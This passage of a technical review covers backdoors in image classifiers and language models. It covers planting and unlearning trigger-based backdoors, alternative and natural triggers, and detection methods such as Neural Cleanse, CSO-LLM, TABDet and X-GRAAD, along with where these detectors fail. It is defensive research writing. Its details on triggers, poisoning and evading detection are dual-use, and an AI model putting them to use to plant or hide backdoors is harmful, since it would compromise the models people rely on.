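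They then applied two existing defences to CIFAR-10 networks. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention maps of a clean model. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards, with chance level at about 10%.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
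| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The paper's introduction mentions success rates above 90% after defences, but none of these eight results is that high. The results are still high enough to show that a defender can't declare a model safe just because the original trigger has stopped working.

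We can be much less certain that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Evasion attacks can often make a clean network give a wrong answer too, using small, carefully chosen changes to the input. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers do nothing in clean networks, but they didn't look for alternative triggers there. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

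Their own results give some support to the sceptical reading. In all 12 combinations with ResNet-18, a search that aimed only for the target label and ignored the trigger direction did at least as well under the same limit on changes to the image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, WaNet's original trigger was always the weakest, with success rates of 54% to 64%, but its alternative triggers were always the most successful, at 99% to 100%. If the alternatives worked because of the backdoor, we would expect the weakest original trigger to have the least successful alternatives.

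Abad and colleagues reply that their guided patterns move the features more closely along the trigger direction, which is true, and that the unguided patterns end up with similar alignment. But in one version of the argument, they define the backdoor region as all features that the head assigns to the target label. That region also includes the features of real images of that class and of every successful evasion attack towards it. To make the claim testable, they would need to define the region more narrowly.

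Abad and colleagues also got an ambiguous result when they tried to make models unlearn the alternative triggers. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models on pictures with alternative triggers and correct labels, but for BadNets, WaNet and Blend, the same triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The backdoor may be hard to remove, or patterns made separately for each picture may have too little in common for the model to learn to ignore them. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that one alternative pattern that works on many pictures would be the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region, and leave finding one for future work.

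When Abad and colleagues changed pictures just enough to cause any mistake, the target label was among the least common wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' idea that the target label's boundary is close to the clean data, but both can be correct. The nearest wrong label may well be "dog" for a picture of a cat and "car" for a picture of a truck. The target label is special because the same small shift moves pictures of every class to it.

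### Removing one backdoor among eight

If several backdoors rely on the same mechanism, removing one might disable the others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in six text-generating language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. The study has no results for classifiers.

Bouger and colleagues studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two make the model switch to French or German, two make it describe something positive or negative, two make it write in upper or lower case, and two make it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They planted all eight in the Llama and Qwen models in one short training run. The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from pre-training, so the researchers added only the other six.

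They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the passages. The text after the trigger was unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. As a control, they trained on the same kind of text without triggers.

In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The control run didn't weaken any of the backdoors, so the models weren't simply forgetting them. The two fixed-sentence triggers kept working almost every time when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoors, although removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors did weaken some of the other kinds.

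Gaperon's backdoors were learned at different stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either the French or the German backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was learned later, weakened both, and removing the French or German backdoor also affected the lower-case one. So removing one backdoor can weaken another even when the two were learned at different times.

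Some of the overlap between French and German was to be expected, because both Gaperon triggers work partly through the model's ordinary language-selection heads. But this shared mechanism can't easily explain the effect on lower-case writing.

### Similar changes or a shared mechanism?

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how similarly two removals change the model. For text containing trigger $b$, they measure how much each attention head's and MLP's output changed during a removal. If $c_m(b')$ is the change in component $m$ when they remove backdoor $b'$, the distance between the two removals is

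$$D(b', b) = \sum_m \big|\, c_m(b') - c_m(b)\, \big| .$$

When this distance was small, trigger $b$ had usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply.

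These correlations are less informative than they look. Bouger and colleagues measured the distance on text that contains trigger $b$. Once the model stops switching to French on such text, for whatever reason, many of its internal outputs will resemble those of a model from which French was removed directly. The small distance could therefore be a result of the backdoor's failure rather than its cause. The calculation also pools measurements from successive training steps, and in the early steps every distance is large and every backdoor still works. Finally, it compares only the size of the change in each component, so two removals that alter the same heads in different directions could still look alike.

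A simpler explanation is that the model learns to ignore uncommon words. All eight triggers are sequences of three uncommon words in otherwise normal text, and every removal run trains the model to carry on normally after such a sequence. Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility and say that triggers of a different length, form or position may behave differently. Their control doesn't rule it out, because the control text contains no inserted words. Removal training with three uncommon words that were never a trigger would be a better comparison. If it also disabled the French backdoor, the shared part would be a general response to odd inputs.

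The fixed sentences show that this can't be the full explanation. Their triggers have the same form as the others, so a model that had learned to ignore every odd three-word sequence would no longer write "MY NAME IS BOB" either. The French backdoor's survival when the "Bob" backdoor was removed is further evidence. Perhaps the model learns to ignore odd words to some extent, which is enough to disable weaker backdoors but not stronger ones.

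The training method may also matter. The backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models were trained in the same run, on the same data, at a rate of 1% each, which could lead a model to handle them all in the same way. The Gaperon results make this less likely to be the full explanation. But the same researchers modeled the later backdoors on the earlier ones, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

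### Planting a dummy backdoor as a defence

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect for defence. A developer would plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping that the removal also disables backdoors an attacker has planted. Because the developer knows the triggers for the harmless backdoors, they don't have to find the attacker's.

In the Gaperon result, which comes closest to testing this, planting and removing a lower-case backdoor weakened two older ones. This is encouraging, but the old and new triggers were all three-word phrases. A defender would not know the trigger's form, so the effect would need to extend to other kinds, such as a single name or an ordinary instruction.

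The defence would also be hard to check. The developer could confirm that the dummy backdoors were gone, but this would be weak evidence that the attacker's was gone too, because in these experiments the fixed-sentence backdoors often survived the complete removal of another one. A classifier's target label is also a fixed answer, so classifier backdoors might resemble "Bob" more than French, though this is only an analogy. To test it, one could plant backdoors for several labels in a classifier, using different kinds of trigger, then remove one and measure the rest with the original head and with new heads.

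### Comparing backdoors between models

It is unclear whether two separately trained models encode the same trigger in a similar way. Ahlers and colleagues found that the best depth for correcting an attack was largely the same in 18-layer and 34-layer networks. This suggests that the trigger is represented at a similar location in both, but it is not evidence about whether it is represented along a similar direction. Abad and colleagues leave open whether an alternative trigger made for one model works on another.

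The directions themselves can't be compared number by number, because feature 17 in one model has no particular connection to feature 17 in another. One would first need a translation between the two feature spaces, for example a matrix $A$ fitted on clean inputs so that

$$A\, g_1(x) \approx g_2(x).$$

If $\hat d_1$ is the trigger direction in the first model, $A\hat d_1$ is its translation into the second. A researcher could add $A\hat d_1$ to the second model's features to see whether this produces the target label, or subtract it from triggered features to see whether this stops the backdoor.

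If the transfer succeeded, the translated direction would also have to be tested in a clean second model. If it produced the target label there too, it would simply represent the target class, and the transfer would not be evidence about backdoors. Alternative triggers need this control for the same reason.

Failure would also be ambiguous, because clean data may not determine how to translate the whole displacement. If part of the displacement is at right angles to all the clean feature vectors, many matrices fit the clean inputs equally well but send that part to different places. Only the part that lies along ordinary, meaningful directions can transfer reliably. The consistent move from Sports to Athlete in Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers suggests that this part can be large.

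## How can a backdoor be detected when neither the trigger nor the task is known?

Someone who downloads an encoder usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what the trigger is or which task the attacker planted it for. The methods they can use to look for one depend on whether they have the training data, the finished classifier, only the encoder, or the inputs that arrive while the classifier is in use.

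### With the training data

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the poisoned examples. Two methods from 2018 take one label at a time and compare the feature vectors of all training examples with that label. If the attacker's target is "airplane", most examples with that label are real airplanes, but a few are frogs or trucks with the trigger. The network classifies both kinds as airplanes for different reasons, so their feature vectors may form separate groups.

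Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction $v$ along which a label's feature vectors vary most. If $\mu$ is the label's average feature vector, each example gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((g(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works only if the poisoned examples differ enough from the rest. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the label's examples is poisoned, and the poisoned and clean averages differ by $\Delta$, this difference adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. When 1% of the examples are poisoned, the difference may need to be about ten times the largest ordinary standard deviation before $v$ points towards the poisoned group.

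Activation clustering, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, divides each label's feature vectors into two clusters. A label is suspicious if, for example, one cluster is much smaller than the other.

Both methods assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that a backdoor can work without this separation.

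Most people who reuse an encoder also get little use from these methods, because they rarely receive the encoder's training data and their own clean data contain no poisoned examples.

### With the finished classifier

Many users have only a trained classifier and some clean inputs. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to search for a backdoor with only these. Making a clean image classifier give every picture the same label should require a large change to the pictures, but in a backdoored classifier a small change is enough for the target label, because the trigger is such a change.

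The search starts by treating one label $t$ as the possible target. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls how much of the pattern covers the picture there. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The search then minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

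The sum falls as more clean pictures get the label $t$, and the other term falls as the pattern gets smaller. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures get the label $t$ when the pattern is added.

They repeat this for every label and compare the pattern sizes. If $s_k$ is the size for label $k$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

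$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_j\, |s_j - \tilde s|}.$$

They flag a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 95, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 80 and the median distance from it is 17.5. The label with size 15 has an index of 65 / (1.4826 × 17.5) = 2.5, so they flag it. The next smallest, with size 60, has an index of 0.8.

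Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had a label with an index above 3, while the highest index in their clean counterparts was below 2. But in a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the search also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. This is not surprising, since about 29 of that many labels would cross the threshold by chance if the sizes followed a normal distribution.

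The pattern the search finds may differ from the attacker's trigger. For the digit classifier, it was a slightly smaller version of the original white square, in the same corner. One of the face classifiers had a trigger covering 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern about a tenth of that size in a different part of the picture. Alternative triggers like this one can survive a repair aimed at the original.

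The outlier test fails if the target label's pattern is no longer unusually small. In a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, this happened when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, or when more than eight labels had their own backdoors. A backdoor that affects only one original class is harder to find because the defender has to search every pair of labels, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

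Even for ordinary backdoors, the search takes longer as the number of labels grows. It took 5.2 hours for the face classifier with 1,283 labels, and could take up to 17 days for more complex models. Stopping most searches early cut the time for the face classifier to 1.3 hours.

### Why the label set matters

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label a classifier has, so it can't test for a backdoor whose target isn't yet a label. With Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors, for example, an attacker can target a person before a user adds them to a face-recognition model's labels. Neural Cleanse might find the backdoor afterwards, but by then the model is ready for use.

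A new head can also hide an ordinary backdoor from the search or make it appear to target a different class. When Zhang and colleagues reused a backdoored sentiment encoder to classify encyclopaedia entries, the model labelled nearly all entries containing the trigger word "Trump" as Animal. A similar search over words could find that an unusually small change produces Animal, which would be a useful warning even though Animal was never the attacker's target.

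In the house-number classifier, the trigger sent only 43% of the pictures to the most common label. The search requires a pattern that works on over 99% of pictures, so the original trigger would not qualify. A trigger that works only on film reviews might leave nothing to find in a news classifier.

The standard test can't flag either label of a two-label sentiment classifier, however small one of the patterns is. With only two labels, both pattern sizes are equally far from the median, so each has an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is too low to be flagged.

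### Searching for trigger words

A search for a trigger in text can't adjust words gradually, as it can pixels in an image. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this difficulty and the less obvious problem that many ordinary words push a text towards a label even without a backdoor.

They trained the instruction-following model Flan-T5-small to classify film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as a trigger for Positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by their effect on the model's answers. For a possible target $t$ and a candidate trigger $z$, the score is

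$$M_t(z) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a clean text whose true label $s$ is not $t$. A low score means that adding $z$ moves many texts towards $t$.

Lower scores are better. The best token for Positive was "Effective", at 0.241, while the trigger word "seriously" scored 0.798 and ranked 830th. The best token for Negative, "bland", scored 0.064, so the search would have wrongly named Negative as the target. The best tokens in the clean model had similar scores, with "loves" at 0.306 for Positive and "awful" at 0.084 for Negative.

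Removing positive words from the search doesn't solve the problem. When the model received only the word "seriously", it gave Positive a probability of at least 0.98, so a filter for positive words would probably have removed the trigger as well.

Li and colleagues instead penalise candidates that change a text's features in the way an ordinary positive word would:

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x,z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big).$$

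Here $\phi$ gives the features at an inner layer and $x'$ is a clean example of the target label. The first difference is the displacement that $z$ causes, and the second difference points from $x$ towards a real positive review. Ranking tokens by $M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$ with $\lambda = 50$ moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

At this setting, a difference of 0.02 in $C_t$ counts as much as a difference of 1 in $M_t$. The word "seriously" therefore rose mainly because it was among the tokens that moved the features least towards positive reviews. For the full trigger phrase, the cosines were mostly slightly negative, so the trigger produces the answer "positive" without making the features at this layer look like those of a positive review.

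Similarly, probes for ordinary French missed the trigger's signal in many layers of the Gaperon models. But Li and colleagues choose the layer by planting a test trigger and finding where it shows the most negative cosines, so their result may not hold in other layers.

The method was tested on Qwen3-4B classifiers that sort questions into seven topics and on Flan-T5-small sentiment classifiers with two labels. The table adds up the results across triggers and ways of poisoning the data. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target label.

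| Method | Backdoored topic models found, of 40 | Clean topic models flagged, of 10 | Backdoored sentiment models found, of 80 | Clean sentiment models flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching real tokens | 38 | 1 | 77 | 0 |
| CSO, searching continuous vectors | 35 | 2 | 71 | 1 |
| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 21 | 7 |
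| CLIBE | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Without the penalty, the token search flagged every clean model and never identified the right target in a backdoored one. This is good evidence that strongly worded tokens were the main obstacle. On the topic models, the full method also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens from two attacks that used "Tell me seriously", each repeated ten times.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem with outlier tests on two labels by using a fixed threshold when a task has fewer than five labels. They flag a model if the best triggers for any label reach an average margin above 0.9. This is reasonable, but the threshold may need adjusting for tasks in which ordinary words have stronger effects.

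The token search took 1,400 minutes for a sentiment model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version, which detects backdoors but doesn't recover the trigger. Both versions require clean examples of each label and assume that the model answers with one token from a fixed list, so they can detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger only if the task is known.

### With only the encoder

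An encoder without a classification head outputs feature vectors, not labels, so a detector can't search for a trigger label by label. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proposed DECREE, a method that looks for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder give many different pictures nearly the same feature vector. If a very small pattern is enough, the encoder is suspected of having a backdoor.

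This detection method suits backdoors that replace a picture's features with something close to a fixed vector, because any head then receives nearly the same input for every triggered picture. It should work less well for backdoors that add a constant shift to the features, because different pictures' vectors become nearly alike only if the shift is much longer than the vectors themselves. A moderate shift could still change a new head's predictions while leaving the feature vectors clearly different.

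Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for image encoders trained without class labels, including CLIP's. It doesn't require knowing the downstream task, but the choice of test images may still matter. If a trigger affects only certain kinds of images, a search that uses other kinds could miss it.

### One detector for several tasks

Another approach is to learn what backdoored models have in common. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector called TABDet on language models known to be clean or backdoored. Each model classified sentences, answered questions, or found the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

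TABDet inserts 62,599 phrases from a collection of books into eight clean texts, at two positions in each. It records the model's final-layer scores, which show its confidence in each answer. The list need not contain the exact trigger, because some phrases on a large list may partially activate the backdoor. In the sentence classifiers, two words from a longer trigger lowered accuracy from 97% to 20%, while the whole trigger lowered it to 2%.

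Scores from different tasks are hard to compare directly because each task produces a different number of them. For each phrase, a sentence classifier yields 32, a question-answering model 96 and a name-finding model 228. TABDet pools the scores by keeping only the shape of their distribution, with extra detail at the extremes, where a few effective phrases would show up. This summary is the same size for every task, so one small neural network can classify all the models.

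Lyu and colleagues trained the detector on 210 models and tested it on another 210, of which 101 had backdoors. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

| Detector | Sentence classification | Question answering | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABDet, trained on all three tasks | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
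| TABDet, trained on one task at a time | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | not applicable | 0.72 |

The score pattern seems more useful for detection than attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents another detector, AttenTD, alongside TABDet. AttenTD relies on the tendency of triggers to draw attention away from other words, and it reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the sentence classifiers.

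Lyu and colleagues conclude that TABDet benefits from what the tasks have in common, but the evidence comes mostly from sentence classification. The gain on each of the other two tasks was only 0.01, which could easily be due to chance with 96 and 46 test models.

These results don't fully support calling TABDet "task-agnostic", because it was tested on the same three tasks it was trained on. We don't know how it would perform on a fourth. The models used to train it had also learned their backdoors on the task they were tested on. A backdoor inherited from a reused encoder might produce a weaker or more scattered pattern in the scores. TABDet is designed to detect inserted words and phrases, not triggers such as a particular writing style.

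### While the classifier is in use

A run-time detector doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance, because the trigger is in the input when an attacker uses it. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) proposed one such detector, X-GRAAD, in *Unmasking Backdoors*. It looks for a token that receives unusual attention and has an unusually strong influence on the answer.

For each token $k$, X-GRAAD adds up the attention $a_k$ that it receives, averaged over all heads and layers. It also calculates $g_k$, the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change to the token's vector would change the winning label's score. If $\bar a$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over the text, the token's score is

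$$(a_k - \bar a)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}.$$

A text's score is the highest score among its tokens. If that score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in the suspicious token so that it no longer matches the trigger, then passes the altered text to the classifier. For most models, the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so X-GRAAD also alters about 5% of clean texts.

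Das and colleagues tested X-GRAAD on BadPre, the backdoor that disrupts many later tasks. They poisoned BERT before training it for any task, then trained it on SST-2 film reviews. X-GRAAD reduced attack success to 0.003. ONION, which removes words that make a text less fluent, reduced it to 0.208, and four other defences left it between 0.760 and 0.991. X-GRAAD's clean accuracy was 92.2%, slightly below the other methods' 93% to 94%.

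This result is promising for encoders whose backdoor task is unknown, because X-GRAAD needs only the finished classifier and clean downstream data. But it comes from one encoder and one dataset, and the trigger was a rare string of letters. An everyday word such as "Trump" may be harder to distinguish from other important words in a text.

The 0.003 is also surprisingly low, because we would expect even a harmless classifier with 92.2% accuracy to label about 8% of positive reviews Negative. Either most of its mistakes were negative reviews labeled Positive, or the attack success rate excludes reviews the model would have got wrong anyway.

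X-GRAAD was less reliable for some other encoders. On AG News, a BadNets backdoor in DeBERTa still succeeded 48.5% of the time against X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% against ONION. For ALBERT, Das and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 65th percentile because the scores for clean and triggered texts were closer together. A defender who has never seen a triggered text might not know to make this adjustment.

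Altering single tokens can still disrupt triggers of several words. After training with "a crimson echo" as the trigger, BERT relied mostly on "crimson", and such alterations reduced attack success from 100% to 5.8%. However, detectors that rely on fluency have trouble with ordinary-looking phrases. Li and colleagues report that ONION, one such detector, caught the string "mb" but not "Tell me seriously".

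### Could output shift serve as a test?

Output shift can be calculated without knowing the old target label, so a defender could insert many candidate words into clean texts and investigate those that cause the largest shifts. TABDet does something similar, but it uses the model's scores, which can change even when the predicted label doesn't.

The defender still needs a good list of candidate triggers. When Lyu and colleagues replaced their 62,599 five-word phrases with 24,267 two-word phrases, TABDet's overall AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.81. The lists differed in both phrase length and number of phrases, so it's unclear which mattered more. For images, there are far too many possible patches to list, so the defender would need a search like Neural Cleanse.

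A large output shift doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor either, even if the inserted word has nothing to do with the task. In a clean sentiment model, inserting "tomatoes" changed the answer on 90% of test reviews in an attack meant to turn Positive into Negative. If 90% of positive reviews switched and negative ones stayed the same, an even split would become 5% Positive and 95% Negative, an output shift of 0.49. Many real backdoors caused shifts close to this on new two-label tasks.

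A clean control model would help, but it would have to respond to ordinary words in the same way as the suspect model. Li and colleagues also point out that a defender who had a clean model for the task could use it instead.

A backdoor confined to one task is harder to detect, because even the correct trigger may cause almost no shift on other tasks. A defender could train heads for several common tasks and repeat the test on each, which might expose the backdoor if one of those tasks resembled the attacker's.

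### Clean models contain triggers too

The "tomatoes" example comes from Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024). They searched 54 clean models from trusted sources for patterns that behave like triggers, and found 315, with at least one in every model. In an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give the same label to 93.8% of 50,000 validation pictures. That patch was about a fifth the size of a trigger that an attacker had planted in another model.

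Some of the 315 are less surprising because they change so much of the picture. One type replaces half of the picture with part of another, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time in clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. But small patches also succeeded 88% of the time on average in these classifiers, so the finding doesn't depend on large changes.

The patterns seem to come largely from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the same dataset, and patches made for one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. This makes it more important to test alternative triggers in clean networks, a control that Abad and colleagues' study of repaired models lacked.

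A search for backdoors may find a natural trigger in a clean model and falsely signal tampering, or it may miss one that an attacker could still use. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of these triggers, and two similar tools found 53 and 65.

Run-time detectors did poorly as well. STRIP mixes each incoming picture with many clean ones and flags it if the classifier's prediction hardly changes. When Tao and colleagues tested it on natural patches that worked on every class, it missed at least 20% of the triggered pictures in 16 of 20 ImageNet models. Activation clustering also failed to identify inputs with natural triggers. Tao and colleagues suggest that natural triggers use features the model has learned from ordinary data, so they don't stand out as foreign patterns do.

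A natural trigger is a false alarm if the defender wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but an attacker who finds it can still use it much like a planted one.

### Theoretical limits

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that no method can distinguish planted triggers from natural features using the training data alone, unless it makes assumptions about those data. Suppose many pictures labelled "dog" contain a tennis ball, and a network learns to treat the ball as a sign of a dog. An attacker may have added those pictures, or they may be ordinary photos of dogs playing with tennis balls. If both explanations would produce the same dataset, analysing it cannot show which is right.

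They then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data and develop a detection method with guarantees under that assumption, so their argument doesn't rule out detection in practice. A defender often has other information too. For example, a person who checks the picture would find a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign clearly suspicious.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that nobody can feasibly detect from its inputs and outputs alone. Their proof uses a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key.

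That result doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some simple kinds of model, the backdoor is undetectable even to a defender with full access to the weights and training data. These proofs rely on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and they don't cover deep networks such as BERT or ResNet in general.

Both results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that ordinary data poisoning produces them. A signature has to match its particular input, so a defender who finds one can't simply copy it to another input. By contrast, a fixed trigger such as "Trump" works on almost any film review, so a defender who happens to try the word can see its effect immediately.
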